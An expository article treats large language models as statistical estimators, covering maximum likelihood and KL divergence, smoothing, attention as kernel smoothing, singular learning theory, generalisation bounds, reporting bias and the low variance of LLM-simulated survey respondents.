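# Large language models as statistical estimators

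## Language models described in a statistician's terms

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Drawing one item according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process produces an answer. Developers set the program's parameters, which number in the billions or more, by fitting them to a very large collection of writing. Statisticians also use finite samples to estimate the distributions behind them, so much of the vocabulary of estimation applies to language models with little change.

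### Probabilities over text

The items are tokens, short chunks of text, often whole words or pieces of words. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, describe a common way of choosing them, byte pair encoding, which merges pairs of characters or bytes that often occur together. This method splits rare words into familiar pieces, so they do not fall outside the vocabulary. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start.

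For a text w made of tokens w₁ to w_T, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

Every distribution over texts factorises this way, so predicting one token at a time loses no generality. The last token has to be a marker that ends the text, and the model has to eventually produce it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with two letters, a and b, in which only another b can follow a b. Any text containing a b therefore never ends, and the probabilities of the finite texts add up to less than one.

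Log loss scores such predictions. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs three, and a token with probability zero costs infinitely many. The entropy of a distribution p, written H(p), is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on data from p. Even a predictor that used p itself would pay it, because text is not fully predictable. A predictor that uses some other distribution q pays an additional amount, the KL divergence:

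$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Average loss is thus H(p) + KL(p||q), and the second term is zero only when q equals p. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is a sum of next-token divergences, each weighted by the probability under p that a text begins with the preceding tokens. A developer who trains a model only to predict the next token is therefore fitting the distribution of whole texts.

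### What training estimates

An estimand is the unknown quantity to be estimated, an estimator is the rule that turns data into a guess at it, and an estimate is the guess the rule produces from a particular dataset. When a developer first fits a language model to a corpus, the estimand is the distribution that produced the text. The estimator is the entire fitting procedure, including the network design and the optimisation algorithm, and the estimate is the fitted model. The estimand is partly an idealisation, because no single random process produced the text on the web, and the developer's choices about what to collect and discard determine which distribution the corpus represents.

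Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of an estimator's guesses over many hypothetical datasets. Variance is the spread of those guesses. A consistent estimator closes in on the estimand as the data grow; whether maximum likelihood does so depends on whether the model family contains the true distribution. (Bias and variance can also describe repeated answers from one fixed model, which is a separate matter.)

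In statistics, "inference" means drawing conclusions about a distribution from data. Engineers use the word for running a trained model on a prompt, which a statistician would call prediction or simulation. Calling the engineers' activity "generation" avoids confusion.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers choose the parameters that minimise total log loss over the corpus. This is maximum likelihood estimation, because the same parameters maximise the probability the model assigns to the corpus. As an example of the scale, Ji and colleagues cite a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus and may well continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises log loss on a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers.

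A further stage uses human preferences. People compare two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x, and developers fit a reward function r with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

An answer whose reward is higher by one should win about 73% of comparisons. Su (2025) points out in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that this reward function is itself a maximum likelihood estimate. Developers then adjust the language model to raise expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The result is a post-trained model, the kind most people use. Its probabilities are no longer fitted only to the distribution of the corpus, and they often lose calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

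### Smoothing, worked by counting

The smallest useful language model uses only counts. Suppose that in some corpus "cat" follows "the" three times, "dog" follows it once and "fox" never does, and that no other word can follow it. The maximum likelihood estimate of each word's probability after "the" is its share of the count, so "cat" gets 3/4, "dog" gets 1/4 and "fox" gets zero. Moving any probability to "fox" would make the observed sample less likely. The model then assigns probability zero to every text containing "the fox", and its loss on any such text is infinite.

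The oldest correction adds one to each count before dividing. The last column of the table gives an assumed true distribution, against which the error of the two estimates can be measured.

| Next word | Count | Maximum likelihood | Add one | Supposed truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 0.75 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.6 |
| dog | 1 | 0.25 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0 | 0 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.1 |

Adding one to each count worsens the fit to the corpus, from 0.81 bits per word under maximum likelihood to 1.06. On new text drawn from the assumed true distribution, the adjusted estimate does better. It averages 1.307 bits per word, barely above the entropy of 1.295, while the maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite average.

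Statisticians call this smoothing, and it accepts bias in exchange for lower variance. Across many corpora, each with four independent occurrences of "the", the maximum likelihood estimate for "fox" averages 0.1, the true probability, so it has no bias. But it is zero in 66% of the corpora and at least 0.25 in the rest. The add-one estimate averages 0.2, but it has a variance of 0.007 and a mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) of 0.017, while both are 0.0225 for maximum likelihood. If the true probability of "fox" were 0.05, add-one would have the larger mean squared error, although it would still avoid the infinite log loss. Smoothing relies on an assumption about what the sample has missed, and the assumption matters less as data accumulate. With n occurrences of "the" and a true probability p, the bias for "fox" is (1 − 3p)/(n + 3), which approaches zero as n grows.

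Adding a constant to every count works poorly for real vocabularies, which have many thousands of tokens. Better methods borrow from related contexts. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, for example, takes a weighted average of the estimates from a long context and a shorter one, so a prediction after "chased the" can also use every word that followed "the" in the training data. Malagutti and colleagues derive an equivalence between adding a constant to counts and label smoothing, a penalty used in neural network training that pulls predictions towards equal probabilities. On two small datasets, some penalties they built from more elaborate counting methods did better than label smoothing.

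### A Markov model that smooths across contexts

A model that predicts the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones is a finite-order Markov model, which students have long programmed as an exercise. Cosma Shalizi (2023) observes in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* that current language models are also finite-order Markov models, because their design sets a maximum context length and earlier tokens don't affect the prediction.

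In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat every possible content of the context window as a state, and each generated token as a move from one state to another. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 states. They prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution, a long-run mix of texts that it approaches whatever the prompt was. They also show that plain counting would fail at full scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens but has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, so practically every context that a user types has no count in the corpus.

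According to Shalizi, the models cope by smoothing. A simple smoothing procedure would find training contexts similar to the present one, pool the words that came next, and sample from the pool. Pooling contexts that are not identical adds bias, since "the vet examined the" and "the jeweller examined the" have different continuations, but it reduces variance because each prediction rests on many more observations. A language model keeps no corpus to search, so it smooths implicitly. It uses one set of parameters for all contexts, so what it learns from one changes its predictions in others. Nobody specified which contexts count as similar. Shalizi presumes that years of competition on benchmarks have selected designs whose smoothing happens to suit text found online. If so, the smoothing might not suit other kinds of sequence.

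The Markov description also has a limit, which Shalizi illustrates with the "even process", a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Predicting it takes only one bit of memory, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. But no finite-order Markov model represents it exactly, because a block of 1s can be longer than any window. The error in the best such model is tiny, since it arises only when 1s fill the entire window, which becomes exponentially rare as the window grows. The larger problem is that a learner that treats each long context as a special case needs far more data than one that has learned to track that one bit. Shalizi leaves open what this implies in practice.

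### Attention as kernel smoothing

Smoothing appears a second time inside the network, and here it is explicit. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass the vectors through layers of an operation called attention. Shalizi reports having read the literature on attention several times without grasping what the operation was for, and then recognising a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson had proposed independently in 1964. Given known pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a new point x₀, their estimate of the missing y is a weighted average:

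$$\hat{y}(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{K(x_i, x_0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j, x_0)}.$$

The kernel K measures similarity. If two known points have similarities 3 and 1 to the new one, and values 10 and 2, the estimate is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2)/4 = 8. Attention uses the kernel

$$K(u, v) = \exp\!\left(\frac{W_1 u \cdot W_2 v}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where d is the length of the vectors and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. In the engineers' terms x₀ supplies the "query", the xᵢ supply the "keys" and the yᵢ are the "values". The points in this average are tokens in the present context. They are not training documents, so attention is a different operation from the pooling of training contexts described above.

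Shalizi credits Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement of the result, in *Transformer Dissection*, as far as a later search could establish. They noted that the kernel is asymmetric, unlike textbook kernels, and found that a symmetric version performed about as well in translation and sequence prediction.

As a form of kernel smoothing, attention has that method's known trade-offs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all keys and queries have length one, attention is smoothing with a Gaussian kernel. The scaling inside the exponential sets the bandwidth, which is how far away a point can lie and still carry substantial weight. A wide bandwidth lowers variance by averaging over many tokens, but adds bias from irrelevant ones. Such averages are also known to be biased near the edge of the data,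 where all the neighbours lie on one side. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard remedy, which is to replace the local average with a local straight line. The method outperformed strong baselines on synthetic regression and recall tasks.

The statistical guarantees for kernel smoothers transfer to attention less easily than the formula does. Classical results assume that the observations are independent and that the kernel is not estimated as part of the fit. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) extends these results to several attention operations running in parallel, under the same assumptions. Tokens in a sentence are not independent, however, and training learns the kernel along with the rest of the model.

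Shalizi insists that the familiarity of the mathematics does not make the results less impressive. A large and able community worked on kernel methods for years, and many people built Markov models of language, but none of them came near what current systems do. In the notebook, Shalizi reacts with "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" and treats the discovery as a reason for humility about how well anyone understood the older tools.

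### The case for statistical treatment

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that large language models call for statistical methods for two reasons. First, they are already statistical objects, since their abilities depend heavily on the training data and their outputs are random draws. Second, they are black boxes and will probably remain so. Billions of parameters interact, so the models' behaviour cannot be derived from first principles. Quite different architectures and optimisation algorithms perform well, so there is no single correct design for a theory to explain. Practice also moves faster than theory. Researchers therefore have to study inputs, outputs and whatever they can measure in between, as biologists do with organisms. For the same reasons, Su doubts that one statistical foundation will emerge and expects a "mosaic" of separate results, each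 fitted to a particular problem.

A commenter on Jessica's blog post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* objected to the word "need" in Su's title. The commenter argued that language models already work and would keep succeeding without new statistical foundations, so new statistical ideas could be useful, even important, without being necessary. That seems right about building the models, which engineers have done largely by trial and error. The objection is weaker when someone has to decide how far to trust a particular answer, because a model's average success does not show how reliable that answer is.

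## What maximum likelihood training converges to

A family of language models almost certainly does not contain the distribution that produced the training text, so maximum likelihood is unlikely to recover that distribution. The estimates can still converge as the corpus grows, and the limit is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the text.

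### The closest member of the family

The split of average loss into entropy and KL divergence comes from adding and subtracting the expected value of log p(w):

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) + \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The expected log loss of a model q on text from p, called the cross-entropy, equals the entropy H(p) plus the divergence KL(p‖q). *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) states this identity for language models. H(p) does not depend on q, so the q that minimises expected loss also minimises the divergence. Statisticians call that q the KL projection of p onto the model family.

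Training minimises the average loss on a finite corpus. For a model fixed in advance, this average converges to the expected loss by the law of large numbers. But training uses the corpus to choose the model, so the chosen model's average loss can be far below its expected loss. For example, if the family contained every distribution over texts, maximum likelihood would assign probability 1/N to each of N distinct documents in the corpus and zero to every other text. If infinitely many texts are possible, the corpus always lacks some of them, so the divergence from p stays infinite however large N becomes. Convergence to the KL projection needs a restricted family, in which average loss approaches expected loss for all members at once.

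### White's theorem and a version for text

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that, under regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the parameter value that minimises KL(p||q), whether or not p belongs to the model family. If p does belong, the minimum is zero and the fitted distribution converges to p.

The standard proofs do not check their conditions for strings of unlimited length, but Cotterell (2026) does in an appendix to *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word rises with its log loss under some language model, and Cotterell needed to establish what a fitted model approaches. The proof treats the training texts as independent draws from p and makes three assumptions.

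The family has to be compact, which here means that no sequence of its members converges to something outside it. Bounded weights mostly ensure this, but the models also need a common cap on their expected text length. Without one, the family could include models that stop after each token with probability 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. Each of these is tight, meaning that it puts no probability on endless strings. But their expected lengths grow from 9 to 99 to 999 tokens and beyond, and the limit of the sequence never stops, so it gives every finite text probability zero. A single function with a finite average under p must also bound the size of every model's log loss on each text, and real texts must have a finite average length.

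Suppose every model in the family gives every token, including the end marker, a probability of at least some fixed η > 0 after every context. The last assumption then guarantees the bound on losses, because the loss on a text of T tokens is at most (T + 1) log(1/η). The expected length of generated text is also at most (1 − η)/η. Networks with bounded weights meet this condition when they end in a softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into positive probabilities.

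Cotterell then proves that KL(p||q) for the fitted model converges, with probability one, to the smallest value available in the family. If several models tie for that value, the estimates approach the set of tied models but may not converge to any one of them. Tied models have equal expected loss but can still differ, especially on prompts that p never produces.

The floor η excludes any p under which some continuation is impossible, so the condition that the proof relies on also makes misspecification likely. The limit also depends on the corpus. As Cotterell observes, a model fitted to *Wall Street Journal* prose and one fitted to Reddit converge to different distributions. Neither distribution necessarily matches what a reader expects. Cotterell cites findings by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler that as models get larger, their log loss predicts reading times better up to a point, then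 worse.

### A fit under misspecification

Suppose half the data come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred at −3 and half from one centred at +3, each with variance 1, while the family contains only single normal distributions. With natural logarithms, the expected log loss of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ² is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{E[(x-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

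The minimum lies at the true mean, 0, and the true variance, 10. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 9 from the squared distance of the clusters from zero.

The fitted curve therefore peaks at 0, where its density is about 28 times the true one. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, an interval that contains 2.3% of the data. The excess loss stays at about 0.67 bits per observation however much data is collected. A curve with mean 3 and variance 1 would describe half the data perfectly, but its excess loss would be 12 bits, because it gives almost no probability to the other half. KL(p||q) penalises q far more for giving almost no probability to common outcomes than for giving too much to outcomes that rarely occur.

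A language model gives each token its own probability, so it does not merge rival answers into a middle one that nobody gives. A normal curve can do so because it has only one peak. No token lies midway between "Sydney" and "Canberra", and if half the corpus continues a sentence with one and half with the other, the model can give each a probability of one half.

Blending does happen when the family cannot distinguish two situations. In Shalizi's even process, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability after an even number of 1s since the last 0, and it must be 1 after an odd number. Suppose a Markov model has a window of even length that contains only 1s. The window doesn't show where the run of 1s began, so the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Its best prediction gives 0 a probability of 1/3, but the correct probability is always either 1/2 or 0.

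The projection also weights each context by its frequency, so an error in a rare context adds little to the loss. Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on strings from artificial grammars, which provided an exact p for comparison. The models handled longer prefixes but not very deeply nested ones, which the grammars seldom produce.

### The normal approximation and why it fails

Classical theory also gives the spread of the estimate around its limit, θ\*. Let A be the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at θ\*, which measures curvature, and let B be the covariance matrix of the first derivatives. For n independent observations,

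$$\hat\theta \approx N\!\left(\theta^*,\ \tfrac{1}{n}A^{-1}BA^{-1}\right).$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. When the family contains p, both A and B equal the Fisher information, and the formula reduces to the textbook A⁻¹/n. Under misspecification, the two formulas can give quite different results. In the two-cluster example, the textbook formula puts the sampling variance of the fitted variance at 200/n, while the sandwich formula gives the correct value, 38/n.

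The same theory also approximates how much estimating parameters from finite data adds to the loss. *CORDIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to correct ratings produced by language models, uses the usual rule that expected excess log loss is the gap between the family's best member and the best unrestricted model, plus about d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the sample size.

These results need A to have an inverse, and in a transformer it has none. Attention compares two tokens through the product W₁u · W₂v. Shalizi points out that multiplying both matrices by any rotation O leaves this product unchanged:

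$$(OW_1u)\cdot(OW_2v) = u^\top W_1^\top O^\top O\,W_2v = W_1u\cdot W_2v,$$

since OᵀO is the identity. Turning O gradually traces out a path of different weights with identical predictions. The loss is constant along the path, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Fisher information is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. With matrices of 128 by 128, a single attention operation has 8,128 independent directions of this kind. Training also fits the vectors that represent tokens, and a compensating change in the matrices can cancel any invertible change to those vectors.

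Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. No amount of data can determine where on the path the weights should lie, so a standard error for an individual weight has no meaning. Any approximate posterior over weights also has to allow for these flat directions. Cotterell's theorem still holds because it concerns the fitted distributions, not the weights.

Using only the product W₁ᵀW₂ as a parameter would remove the rotations. Other redundancies are harder to remove. Suppose an effect has size ab, where a and b are weights, and its true size is zero. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is then equally good. These pairs form a cross, which no smooth change of coordinates can turn into a line.

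### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models and set it out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. The central quantity is the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

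where λ is the learning coefficient and m, its multiplicity, is usually a minor correction. In a regular model the region is an ellipsoid with a width proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so λ = d/2. Flat or nearly flat directions make the region larger and λ smaller, as a few simple cases show.

| Excess loss near the minimum | Parameters | Half the parameter count | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
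| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v² (the cross) | 2 | 1 | 1/2, with m = 2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Watanabe showed that λ replaces d/2. In Bayesian prediction, which averages over parameter settings according to their posterior probability, the expected excess loss is about λ/n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for data compression: some code that transmits a model and then the data needs only about λ log n more than the ideal length, where a regular model needs (d/2) log n more. The excess loss of maximum likelihood also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant is not λ in general. It depends on the largest value of a random function over the set of best parameters.

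According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient λ. When their losses differ, it favours the one with the lower value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of observations and L is the expected loss. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 nats and a λ higher by 100. The posterior favours the simpler solution until n reaches about 1.4 million, and the more accurate one after that. Researchers have seen similar switches in networks trained by gradient descent, but the theory covers only the Bayesian case.

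### Estimates for language models

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for much smaller networks, and exact values are known mainly for linear networks. For larger models, researchers estimate a local version, which measures the volume around the weights that training reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that they do this because the global minimum is rarely available.

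The usual method for estimating λ starts at the trained weights and takes many small random steps, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a scale factor. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked these estimates through the training of a two-layer language model and used them to divide the training into stages.

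Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their estimates were in the hundreds, while d/2 for the largest model is about 3.4 billion. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that this model behaves like one with fewer than a few thousand parameters. The team calls these values unrealistic. The estimates change with the sampler's temperature, which should cancel out in theory, and the sampler is too unstable to use at the one temperature recommended on theoretical grounds.

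Relative values of the estimated λ look more trustworthy than absolute ones. The same team rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the number of grid levels a model needed grew almost linearly with its estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). This supports comparing estimates within one training run, but it doesn't show that their scale is right, since estimates that were all wrong by the same factor would give an equally straight line.

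*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) casts doubt on what the sampler measures. In Pythia-1B, the paper reports, the standard settings move each weight by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions, so the draws leave the neighbourhood that λ is supposed to describe. A pull strong enough to keep them there outweighs the information from the loss. The paper instead measures curvature directly for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints, on a bracket-matching task. The number of directions that counted as constrained rose without levelling off as the criterion was tightened. On that evidence, the effective number of parameters depends on how small a difference in loss one cares about. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so it can't show how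 general the pattern is.

Half the parameter count probably greatly overstates a language model's complexity. The size of the overstatement is unknown, and a prediction of excess loss from λ/n would have little support.

### Dependent text and incomplete training

All of these results assume independent observations, but the tokens in a document are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues describe this assumption as a severe weakness for theories of language. Extensions to dependent data exist, but they usually require ergodicity, which natural language probably lacks. In an ergodic process, averages over one long enough stretch match averages over the whole process. Urdshals and colleagues work around the problem by treating each full context window as one observation. With windows of 2,048 tokens, a trillion tokens count as about 490 million observations. These observations are still not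 independent when documents span several windows or copy one another.

White's theorem and Cotterell's both concern the exact maximum of the likelihood. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which may end at a local optimum, and they often stop before it converges. Cotterell notes that exact fitting is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a network with three nodes. The consistency theorem therefore describes the best model in the family, but does not guarantee that a particular training run will find it.

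### Generalisation bounds for transformers

Consistency theorems also don't establish how much data is enough. Generalisation bounds address this by giving an upper limit on the loss on new text at a finite sample size.

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, study a stylised source of text. Each document has a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, and the probability of the next token combines a factor shared by all documents with a factor specific to that context. For n documents of length T and a vocabulary of W tokens, they prove that a suitably sized transformer has an expected excess loss of at most the order of

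$$\frac{W}{n} + n^{-\frac{2\beta_1}{2\beta_1+D_1}} + T^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{2\beta_2+D_2}} + W^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{m_2-1}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. W/n is the cost of learning a vector for each token. The next term is the cost of learning the shared factor, where β₁ measures its smoothness and D₁ is the number of preceding tokens it uses times the length of their vectors. The third term covers the hidden context, which the transformer has to estimate from the document itself, and so it falls as documents get longer. The last reflects the finite number of tokens, with m₂ the length of the vectors used for context.

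The rates can be extremely slow. With β₁ = 1 and five preceding tokens represented by vectors of length 10, the second term is n to the power −1/26, and halving it takes about 67 million times as many documents. Kong and colleagues expect much faster rates if the shared factor has a simpler hidden structure. They assume independent documents, bounded weights, an exact minimiser of the training loss, and a loss that counts only the last token of each document. They also assume that the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities stays above a fixed positive number, whereas in real text most tokens are nearly impossible at any given point.

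Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, allow the true process to lie outside the model family. They bound the generalisation gap, the amount by which expected loss on new text exceeds training loss. For N independent sequences of length T from a process with finite memory, the expected gap is at most

$$(2B + \log W)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I}{2NT}}.$$

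Here B caps the size of the network's output scores. I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights, or how much the weights reveal about the data. The mixing quantity τ reflects how long a context window influences later ones. The bound limits only the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text, so a model with a high loss on both would satisfy it.

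In Kavian and colleagues' experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, longer contexts lowered test loss but lowered training loss more, which widened the gap. The bound is very loose at the scale of real models. A window of 2,048 tokens keeps part of its old contents until 2,048 new tokens have arrived, which makes τ at least 8,192. With a corpus of a trillion tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and B = 10, the formula then guarantees a gap below one nat per token only if the weights hold less than about 46 kilobytes of information about the corpus. Kavian and colleagues also prove a version that needs only an approximate description of the weights, which could be far shorter. To plan training runs, developers instead use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to measured losses.

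## Which quantity a model's answers estimate

Maximum likelihood training moves a language model towards the distribution that produced its training text. Most users want to know something else, such as how likely an event is or what the best answer to a question is. These quantities can differ even for a coin toss, so output probabilities that estimate one of them accurately can be wrong for another.

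### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three targets. The distribution of text describes how often writers continue a passage in each possible way. The distribution of events describes how often things happen in the world. The best response is the single answer most likely to be right, and a model that gives it puts all its probability on that answer.

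In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 70% of written accounts of its tosses end in heads because writers like to mention heads.

| Task | Target | Ideal probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story about a toss | Text | 0.7 |
| Give the coin's chance of heads | Events | 0.6 |
| Guess a toss that nobody has seen | Best response | 1 |

The last row follows from counting correct guesses. Someone who guesses heads with probability q is right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. Matching the coin, with q = 0.6, gives 52% correct guesses, while always guessing heads gives 60%. Log loss on the coin's outcomes is instead lowest at q = 0.6, and it becomes infinite at the first tails for a predictor that gives heads a probability of one.

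The ideal text probabilities depend on the situation that the prompt describes. If the writer saw a coin toss and always reports it faithfully, the reports have the same distribution as the tosses. A rational writer who has to guess, and knows the coin is biased toward heads, always says heads, and a base model that reproduced such text perfectly would do the same. Low diversity in a model's answers to questions can therefore result from accurate imitation, although post-training also reweights answers.

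Wagner and Abend argue that published research often confuses these targets. For example, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability when a prompt asks which word is most likely to come next. The two should differ, because a continuation should follow the frequencies in text, while the answer to the question should nearly always be the most frequent word. Hu and Levy treated the difference as a weakness in the models.

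In a 2022 survey, roughly 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that matched the distribution of opinion would assert this, perhaps confidently, in about one conversation in ten. The share of people who give an answer also differs from the probability that the answer is right. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 75% of the time.

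A user who wants the coin's chance of heads can ask the model to state a number. Wagner and Abend consider this the only common use of output probabilities that aims to match the distribution of events. But the stated numbers may not add up to one, and complicated distributions are hard to put into words. Calibration measures how well such numbers match outcomes.

### Reporting bias and green bananas

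Writers mention what seems worth mentioning, so how often people write that something happened can differ from how often it happens. This difference is called reporting bias. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, which found that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom state the colour of a yellow banana.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 5% of bananas are green and the rest yellow, and that writers mention the colour of 40% of the green ones and 1% of the yellow ones. Among bananas whose colour appears in print, the green share is

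$$\frac{0.05\times 0.40}{0.05\times 0.40+0.95\times 0.01}\approx 0.68.$$

A larger corpus only makes the estimate of this share more precise. With 10,000 mentions of a banana's colour, the standard error is about half a percentage point, and with a million it is a tenth of that. The estimate converges to 68%, although the true share is 5%.

The deeper difficulty is that different worlds can produce the same text. If 68% of bananas were green and writers were equally likely to mention a banana's colour whichever it was, the printed mentions would look the same. The true share is therefore not identifiable from such mentions, as with the rotated attention matrices, but here the alternatives differ in something the reader wants to know.

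Other kinds of text can help. A botany textbook may say that ripe bananas are yellow, and a wholesaler's records may list every crate. A model also trained on these could answer a direct question correctly and still overuse "green" when it continues a story. But inferring events from reports requires knowing or assuming how the two are related, so the model needs either further text that describes this relationship or an assumption about how people report.

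### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers in several fields now describe a person to a model, ask it survey questions as if it were that person, and use the answers in place of human ones. The model's answers could reflect what such people write online, the range of answers they would give, or the best guess for a person of that description. If guesses are scored by squared error, the best guess is the average answer of people who fit the description.

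A sample made of best guesses has too little spread, even if every guess is perfect. For an answer Y and a profile X,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The average answers contain only the first part, which is the variation between profiles. The variation among people who share a profile is missing.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) based their profiles on 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Study. They gave GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, each person's age, race, income, party, ideology and other traits, and asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They did this 30 times per person and compared the model's ratings of 11 groups with human ratings.

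The overall synthetic averages were fairly close to the human ones. Every synthetic mean lay within one standard deviation of the human mean, a loose standard, and the ranking of the groups was largely right. Averages within subgroups were less accurate, with errors of 10 to 20 points in ratings of parties and ideological groups. Synthetic Democrats, for example, rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats do.

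The synthetic answers varied far too little. The gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one had a standard deviation of 16.1 in the synthetic data and 31.4 among people. The synthetic data also overstated how much this gap had grown since 2012, at 12.5 points instead of 7.8. A researcher who used the synthetic data to plan a study of that growth, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting it, would recruit 16 people but would need 129 based on the human data. With 16 people, the chance of detecting it would be about 15%.

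The synthetic data also misrepresented relationships between variables. When Bisbee and colleagues regressed the ratings on personal traits, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between synthetic and human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt gave noticeably different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

More recent models have a different problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026, *Answering the persona, not the person*) built 14,000 synthetic respondent profiles, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions and estimated how much of the variation in answers the profiles could predict. The table gives their results as fractions of the variance in the human answers. The unpredicted part for each model is calculated from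 their published figures.

| Source of answers | Predicted by profile | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Exact average for each profile | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's answers vary about three times as much between profiles as human answers do, but only a third as much among people who share a profile. Its total variation is still close to the human total, so a check of overall spread would find little wrong. Repeating the same question produced only 12% of the human variation that profiles leave unexplained. The models also relied heavily on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question.

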